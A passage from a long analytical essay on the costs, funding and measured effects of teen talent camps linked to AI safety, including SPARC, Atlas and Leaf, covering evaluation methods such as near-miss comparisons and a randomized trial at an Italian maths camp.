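| Atlas Fund, for fellows' projects | | $1,000,000 |
| Total | | $6,740,000 |

The total excludes travel, premises and staff. Scholarships account for $5.24 million of it, or about $43,700 per fellow. Finalists received $1,000 and some books but did not attend the program. EuroSPARC had cost about $6,000 a place, including travel. The critic guessed that the full cost of an Atlas place was between $80,000 and $90,000.

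That was slightly high. Atlas reported spending $8.11 million in 2022, or about $73,000 per fellow, though the figure is about $69,000 if $500,000 of the spending went to finalists. The first version of its 2022 filing showed only $3.53 million. Atlas later counted scholarships as costs when it awarded them, and the $4.58 million difference is close to the $4.64 million it owed at the end of 2022, so the lower figure probably left out scholarships that fellows had yet to claim.

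In 2023 spending fell to $4.46 million, or about $45,000 per fellow. The critic had concentrated on the scholarships, but awards to fellows and finalists made up just under $1 million of the total. Excluding these awards, each place cost about $35,000, almost six times as much as at EuroSPARC. Premises cost $1.13 million, although Atlas earned $364,000 by renting out space.

The comparison with SPARC was still the critic's best argument. SPARC and ESPR had for years attracted students bound for places like MIT and Oxford without paying them, and the critic suspected that an unconditional $5,000 would bring in just as many good applicants. A commenter with experience of talent camps agreed that the money was unlikely to improve the applications much, and thought Atlas could choose better by awarding scholarships after the summer program.

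Atlas's leaders declined to answer because the post had leaked private documents and made an accusation against a student. The post had also repeated rumors that were easy to check. A coffee table said to have cost $10,000 had a list price of around $2,200, and Atlas had already sold it. Open Philanthropy addressed only a possible conflict of interest in the first grant, saying that the investigator had followed its disclosure policy and that its decision-makers had approved the investigator's continued work on the grant.

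Most of the defense came from fellows and bystanders. Some fellows disputed the claim that many of them were rich. Vollmer had polled the fellows on whether a full college scholarship would help them. Of the 50 to 60 who answered, seven said their parents were already paying for everything, nine already had full scholarships, and 36 said a full scholarship would help their careers or reduce their loans. The critic objected that fellows had a reason to say yes if they thought more money might follow. Another fellow, whose family could afford college, valued the scholarship because it could pay for a year of unpaid work abroad. Many fellows had not yet spent any of the money.

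Other commenters argued that need was irrelevant. If a few exceptional people account for most of a program's impact, it can be worth paying a great deal to attract one more of them, and students from rich families may need a larger prize to notice. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the scholarship changing who applies. Atlas could have tested that when it cut the award by 80 percent, by comparing the number and quality of applicants before and after the cut, but it published no such comparison. It had 99 fellows in 2023, so $10,000 was enough to fill the places, but that doesn't show whether the smaller award changed who applied.

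A fellow whom Atlas had hired as a junior counselor argued that fewer than 500 people worked full-time on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), so introducing perhaps 60 able students to the problem could matter a lot. The fellow also thought it would take five to ten years to judge the results. If one fellow in ten entered the field because of Atlas, each added researcher would have cost about $730,000 at 2022 prices, without discounting for the delay. Someone who thinks good researchers are scarce enough might accept that price, but would want evidence for the one-in-ten rate.

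### Why Atlas closed

In November 2023 Vollmer announced that Atlas would run no more programs. The closing letter gave three reasons. Funders were unlikely to support growth to hundreds of students a year. The program had helped talented young people pursue ambitious projects, but "to a lesser degree than I initially hoped." Vollmer and other staff also expected to do more good by working on AI safety themselves, because AI was advancing quickly.

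Only the second reason is about how well the program worked, and it is hard to interpret without knowing what Vollmer had hoped for. The third would have been a reason to stop even if Atlas had been doing well, since its staff could apparently have started working on AI safety immediately, while its students needed years. Closing took time, and in 2024 Atlas spent another $827,000, including $580,000 on premises. At the end of that year it still owed about $1.6 million in grants and scholarships.

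### Leaf moves online

Leaf spent far less and reported more about what went wrong. Jamie Harris took over the program after its first residential course and set out to help exceptional teenagers, mostly aged 16 and 17, explore how they could do the most good. Over three years Leaf tried three residential programs and four kinds of online course. The online courses covered doing good in general, choosing a degree, a particular problem such as AI, or a school subject.

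| Program | Format | Applications | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a Better Future, 2021 | Residential | About 70 | All 16 students offered a place came |
| Building a Better Future, 2022 | Residential | 174 | Views on which problems matter shifted, but later engagement was disappointing |
| Two courses, early 2023 | Online: doing good; choosing a degree | 138 | Some students changed their degree choices, but fewer wanted that course |
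| Changemakers Fellowship, 2023 | Residential | 755 | Disappointing results after three months |
| History to Shape History, late 2023 | Online: school subject | 153 | Students changed plans about as often as after Changemakers |
| Three courses, early 2024 | Online: history, mathematics, AI | 1,563 | Most fellows reported changes to their career plans |

The 2022 course also bore out some of the concerns from the forum debate. Harris noted anecdotal evidence of harms, including signs that some students had felt overwhelmed, but gave no numbers. Some teenagers may well find it too much to spend a few days in intense discussion that can change their view of the world's biggest problems.

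Harris and Michael Noetel evaluated the Changemakers Fellowship by comparing accepted students with applicants who had narrowly missed out, adjusting for remaining differences between the groups. No one had run such a comparison for SPARC or ESPR. After three months, they found some positive changes, but fewer than the cost seemed to justify. Harris guessed that the program was only about a third as cost-effective as the 2022 course, despite having more than four times as many applicants to choose from, and stopped giving priority to residential programs.

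Some of the strongest Changemakers students had also taken Leaf's online courses or attended Non-Trivial, another fellowship for teenagers. Harris concluded that they had gained about as much from those as from the residential program. This is some evidence that the best students don't need an expensive camp. But three months is too short to see career changes, and Leaf's program differed from SPARC, so the result should lower expectations for SPARC only a little.

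The online courses were much cheaper. The early 2024 cohort cost about £30,000, or £40 for each student who finished at any level and £250 for each of the most promising students who completed the full fellowship. Parents donated £5,600. One former student's TikTok video drew 100,000 views and helped bring in applications. *The Mathematics of Morality* attracted five times as many applications as the course on AI, which suggests that a familiar subject may reach able teenagers better than the problem a funder cares about.

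Harris had less rigorous evidence for these courses than for the program they replaced. Students rated them 9 out of 10 and said their plans had changed, but Atlas's fellows had been just as enthusiastic, and Leaf had not put the online courses through a near-miss comparison. This matters less for a course at £250, which can be worth running even if it helps few people. Leaf also tried placing six students as interns with organizations. By mid-2024 it counted one clear success and one placement that had probably been a net loss for the host.

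Leaf's data on how teenagers discover effective altruism are only suggestive. Among 63 people who had become involved in their teens, the most common sources were Leaf, Non-Trivial and school. If that is right, such programs reach some teenagers who are new to the ideas, whereas many of ESPR's students in 2017 already knew them. But the people Leaf can easily survey probably include many who came through Leaf. A researcher on the EA Survey also warned that differences in so small a sample could be noise. If seven of the 63 named a source, for example, the true share could be anywhere from about 5 to 21 percent.

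### SPARC, Atlas and Leaf compared

| | SPARC | Atlas | Leaf's online courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Exceptional mathematical ability | Ability, initiative and curiosity, worldwide | Able teenagers, mainly in Britain, often by school subject |
| Length | Up to two weeks, residential | 9 to 11 days, residential | About five weekly online discussions |
| Cost per student | About $12,000 | About $73,000 in 2022 and $45,000 in 2023 | About £250 for a completed fellowship |
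| Stated purpose | Better quantitative thinking, applied to the real world | Empower exceptional students to understand and change the future | Explore how best to help others |

The SPARC figure is Open Philanthropy's 2022 grant divided among 30 students a year for two years, so it is too low if other donors paid part of the cost. The Leaf figure may leave out some staff time. Still, an Atlas place in 2023 cost roughly 140 times as much as a completed Leaf fellowship. Leaf therefore cost less per recruit if more than one in 140 of the students who completed it entered AI safety because of the course, even if every Atlas fellow entered the field because of Atlas.

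Like the earlier cost formula, that calculation treats all recruits as equally valuable, an assumption that supporters of selective camps would reject. SPARC is easier to defend than Atlas because it needs only about 37 times Leaf's effect per student to break even. Two weeks with leading AI researchers might conceivably have that large an effect on a student who is already among the best in the country.

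## 2024 to 2026: Open Philanthropy leaves SPARC, and talent programs are asked for proof

Less than a year after Atlas announced its closure, SPARC lost its main funder. Open Philanthropy gave the camp $180,000 in August 2024, about half what it had paid per year since 2022. Open Philanthropy's *SPARC — General Support* calls this an "exit grant" for operating costs and gives no reason for the exit.

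Open Philanthropy also ended its support for FABRIC, a Czech nonprofit that runs ESPR and several similar camps. FABRIC had received $1,436,000 over two years, according to Open Philanthropy's *FABRIC General Support*. *FABRIC General Support 2024* records an exit grant of $582,000, enough for about one more year. Open Philanthropy left SPARC and ESPR at about the same time, which looks more like a decision about this kind of program than a judgment of either camp.

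### Why Open Philanthropy may have left

In June 2024 Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main funder, announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes," which made up less than 5 percent of its yearly grantmaking. It explained that its leaders had spread their time over too many strategies, and told the affected grantees that the decision was "not reflective of the value of their work." It took responsibility for the decision, which Open Philanthropy's staff had not made.

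Readers on the EA Forum asked which sub-causes it meant. One offered a partial list that included wild animal welfare and research on digital minds but no camps. That reader mainly knew about animal welfare, though, so SPARC could have been on the actual list. SPARC could also have lost its funding because the standard for grants rose. Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that staff would now be more selective about grants that took up Good Ventures' attention. Or the staff may have stopped believing in the camp. Neither funder has said which of these was the reason.

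Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the rationality forum LessWrong, thinks the wider withdrawals were about reputation. He made the case in 2025 on a podcast hosted by Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton. In the hosts' summary, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he argues that Good Ventures co-founder Dustin Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, in Habryka's account, a project had to be *obviously* low-risk, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts called the episode "pretty one sided." They note in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025) that Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response.

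Habryka was not a neutral observer, since Open Philanthropy had cut some of Lightcone's funding. Moskovitz had also rejected this explanation in the 2024 forum discussion, calling "PR risk" too narrow a description and saying that energy, attention and political influence were scarcer than money. He also objected to the rationality community's willingness to accommodate fringe views, and said he could at least control whether he paid for it. A commenter on the podcast thought this objection was moral and that Habryka had recast it as a worry about image. Either motive could have counted against a camp with "rationality" in its name, but there is no direct evidence that either did.

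### Who pays for the camps now

SPARC's organizers wrote on Manifund that they had run the camp every year since 2012, which includes the summer of 2025. SPARC announced a 2026 camp from July 22 to August 1 at California State University, East Bay. SPARC is now its own nonprofit and no longer needs CFAR as its fiscal sponsor.

Most of SPARC's known income comes from quantitative trading firms, which use mathematical models to trade securities. The organizers reported $120,000 from these sponsors, against a yearly cost of $100,000 to $150,000, and said they would rather not depend on these firms alone. The firms have an interest in the camp because they hire from the same small group of gifted young mathematicians. A former Jane Street trader teaches the class on markets, and Citadel has sent a guest speaker. Nothing public suggests that the sponsors shape the rest of the curriculum. Still,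 students choosing between finance and AI safety will hear about both at a camp funded by trading firms.

The new budget works out at $3,300 to $5,000 per student, far less than the $12,000 implied by Open Philanthropy's 2022 grant, though some of that grant may have paid for alumni events or other camps. At the lower cost, to be as cost-effective as Leaf's online course, SPARC needs about 10 to 15 times the course's effect per student, instead of 37 times.

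ESPR also survived. FABRIC lists an ESPR camp in Somerset, England, in August 2025 and another from July 26 to August 5, 2026. It had closed applications for the 2026 camp by that spring. ESPR names Carina Initiatives as its funder. FABRIC's *FAQs* for ESPR's sister camp, the Program on AI and Reasoning (PAIR), confirm that FABRIC runs both camps but do not name a funder. Carina Initiatives describes its goal as a better system for developing mathematical talent in the United States. That goal does not include AI safety, and an English camp for students from all over the world is an odd fit for it.

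FABRIC's program has shrunk from four listed camps in 2024 to three in 2025 and two in 2026. One of the 2024 camps, a joint venture with SPARC, alternates between Europe and the United States, so its absence in 2025 may not be a cutback. The Asian camp is also no longer listed. Tighter funding would explain the smaller program, though FABRIC has not said so.

Open Philanthropy no longer funds SPARC, but AI remains a large part of what the camps teach, and AI safety researchers still help to run them. SPARC's AI safety instructors have worked at MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, and BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety. Anthropic, which builds the Claude models, has provided a guest speaker. FABRIC has put its most technical AI material into PAIR, a camp that began in 2023 and takes students aged 16 to 21 with basic programming skills. They study how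 current AI systems work, mathematical theories of the human mind, and how the two relate. Jan Kulveit, who directed the first two PAIR camps, leads a research group in Prague on making AI "aligned with human interests".

### What the students went on to do

Neither camp has published a count of its alumni's careers. SPARC says its alumni include "world-class researchers and leaders of high valuation companies." ESPR has almost 400 alumni, most still at university or younger, who are "composing music, founding startups, researching AI," and writing science fiction and theorems. These descriptions are plausible, given how the camps choose students.

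Very few alumni have written about attending, and those who have are unrepresentative. Neel Nanda, who went to ESPR at 17, has since worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, studying what happens inside AI models. Evan Chen, who went to SPARC twice as a student, is best known for training students for mathematics competitions. Another former student wrote *SPARC applications are now live* to encourage LessWrong readers to apply. According to the post, people around CFAR started SPARC to interest mathematics students in AI alignment and effective altruism, and its focus has since broadened. Former students who lost interest in these subjects have little reason to post about the camp on LessWrong or the EA Forum.

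Even a full count would not show whether a camp makes AI safer, because a camp that draws students toward AI in general may increase the danger as well as the effort to contain it. Nanda does safety research at a company that builds some of the world's most capable AI, and some of the alumni who start companies or research AI presumably build such systems too. Suppose a camp leads two students into safety research and one into making AI more powerful, and none of them would otherwise have worked on AI. If the third student adds more than twice as much risk as each of the others removes, the camp has made the world less safe.

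Camps like SPARC select for the sort of student who might become a successful founder, and such a founder can hire hundreds of engineers. AI work is also hard to sort into "safety" and "building." Paul Christiano, one of SPARC's founders, helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. The technique makes models better behaved and also much more useful as products, and safety researchers still disagree about whether it has done more good than harm. Christiano defended SPARC by arguing that thoughtful people would build technology more carefully. If that is true, even an alumnus who builds AI could count as a success, but nobody has measured whether the camp leads its alumni to build more carefully.

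### More junior researchers and less time

SPARC's early funders could reasonably assume that AI safety needed almost anyone talented who was willing to work on it. That assumption is weaker in 2026. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the field's talent shortages, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish AI safety research programs this year. In 2023, a defender of Atlas put the number of people working full-time on AI alignment at under 500. Żurek finds that the field is short of senior mentors, experienced managers, grantmakers and people who can build organizations.

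A recruit therefore adds less than before if someone nearly as good would have taken the same job. To account for this, the earlier cost formula would have to multiply the share of students who enter the field because of the camp by the fraction of their jobs that would otherwise have stayed empty or gone to someone clearly worse. If that fraction is a quarter, each real addition to the field costs four times as much.

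Some exceptional teenagers will probably become senior researchers, as a supporter of SPARC could answer, but becoming a good mentor takes many years, and many people who work on AI safety doubt that there is that much time. Ryan Kidd, who helps lead MATS, puts the median time to artificial general intelligence at "a few years." A student who is 16 in the summer of 2026 will finish a four-year degree at about 22, in 2032. On Kidd's estimate, the most important decisions may well have been made by then.

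If AI does not outperform even very strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation until some time between 2047 and 2050, the same student would have more time to work after university, 15 to 18 years. However, that is a demanding milestone, and less capable systems could cause serious harm well before it.

The time before a recruit does useful work can matter more to a funder than an ordinary discount rate. A funder who sees an 80 percent chance that work after 2032 will come too late should multiply SPARC's cost per useful recruit by five, while one who sees a 10 percent chance should raise it by only about a tenth. Atlas's staff believed that little time was left when they closed their program.

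### The audit of talent programs

People who run programs for older students have less excuse for not knowing the programs' effects, because participants can start work within months. In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety, audited what 17 such programs, including MATS and BlueDot, had published. SPARC and ESPR were not among them. By then, donors had given at least $70 million to AI safety talent programs.

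| What a program had published | Programs, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost of each outcome | 1 |
| A response rate for the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats beside its main figure | 2 |

MATS was among the most open of the 17. In its alumni survey, 78 percent of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. But only 46 percent of alumni responded, and 30 percent said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suspected that people this keen would often have entered the field anyway.

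She proposed a near-miss comparison that programs could run on past applicants:

1. Choose the outcome in advance, such as working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admissions decision.
2. Retrieve the old application scores, after getting applicants' consent or establishing another legal basis for using them.
3. Find the people who scored just above and just below the cutoff.
4. Look up what both groups did next, mostly from public career profiles and publications.
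5. Compare the groups, combining several programs if each is too small.

The program's effect is the jump in the outcome at the cutoff:

effect = average outcome just above the cutoff − average outcome just below it

The comparison works if the two groups would have had similar careers without the program, which is likely when scores are noisy. Thomas-Walters cited a senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers when they were starting out and again later. The senior researcher had initially rated the two who did best "somewhat above average" and "below average."

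Small cohorts are the most serious practical difficulty. Suppose 10 percent of applicants who narrowly miss admission enter AI safety anyway, and a program raises this to 15 percent. A simple comparison would need about 680 people on each side of the cutoff for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and SPARC has admitted only about 450 students in its history. If the program raised the figure to 30 percent, about 60 people on each side would be enough. So if SPARC has kept its old applications, it could probably detect a very large effect on students near the cutoff, but not a modest one.

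Kidd objected that results arrive too slowly. MATS's most valuable results, such as new research organizations, typically take 6 to 18 months to appear, and he thought the field had little time. He was also answering a reader who wanted MATS to admit some applicants at random, which he feared would waste volunteer mentors' time. Thomas-Walters replied that urgency favored her design, which uses old records and leaves admissions unchanged. She was right about that, and the delay is no longer much of an obstacle for SPARC, because its first students are now around 30, old enough for their careers to be studied.

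Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had investigated MATS in detail without publishing the results. It may have done the same for SPARC. He suggested that well-funded programs had little incentive to commission outside evaluations, which would help explain why SPARC went so long without one.

An organizer from ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses, raised a problem that more data would not solve. The organizer expected the best three participants in a typical group of 15 to have more impact than the other 12 combined, but a near-miss comparison would exclude them because they are far from the cutoff. Thomas-Walters answered that such people are also the most likely to succeed without help. That is probably true on average, but a camp that led one exceptional student to choose AI safety over trading could justify years of costs, and her method would miss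 that effect. She acknowledged that her method is better suited to deciding whether a program should admit 70 people instead of 60 than to deciding whether it should exist.

### What a randomized trial can measure

Random selection would include the best applicants too, and economists have already used it at a camp for gifted teenagers. *Mathematics camps* (Aparicio Fenoll, Coda Moscarola and Zaccagni, 2021) studied a three-day camp in the Italian Alps run by Mathesis, an association of mathematics teachers. Students aged 14 to 18 worked in teams of about six on problems outside the school curriculum.

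Teachers normally choose a few of the best students in each class. For the 2019 camp, they each named one extra, and the researchers then excluded one nominee per class at random, so even a teacher's first choice could end up in the control group. After removing classes with last-minute replacements and students who had not completed both questionnaires, the researchers compared 988 students who attended with 400 who did not. All of them answered the second questionnaire a week after the camp.

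| Outcome | Attended | Did not attend |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems solved, out of 5 | 4.62 | 4.42 |
| Self-rated neuroticism, from 1 to 10 | 6.08 | 6.45 |
| Self-rated extroversion, from 1 to 10 | 7.35 | 7.03 |

After adjustment for family background and class, the camp raised the mathematics score by 0.19 problems, or 0.26 standard deviations, a respectable gain for three days. Students who attended were more likely to say they would go to university, but no more likely to say they would study science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Of the outcomes measured, intended field of study is the closest to what SPARC's funders cared about. The result is only weak evidence about SPARC, which lasts much longer and includes direct discussion of careers.

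Students with higher school marks in mathematics gained less. The estimates imply an improvement of about 0.22 problems for a student with 8 out of 10 and almost none for a student with full marks. The test was too easy to show whether a camp that recruits Olympiad competitors would also produce small gains. The control group already solved an average of 4.42 of the five problems, so the strongest students had little room to improve.

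The trial cannot measure the camp's effect on careers. To keep the excluded students cooperative, Aparicio Fenoll and colleagues offered the younger ones a place the following year and the oldest a summer school at the University of Turin. A follow-up in adulthood would therefore compare students who had all been offered something similar. A trial of SPARC's effect on careers would require turning some excellent applicants away for good and then waiting about ten years. With 30 places a summer, SPARC would also need more than 30 years to admit as many students as attended in the Italian trial.
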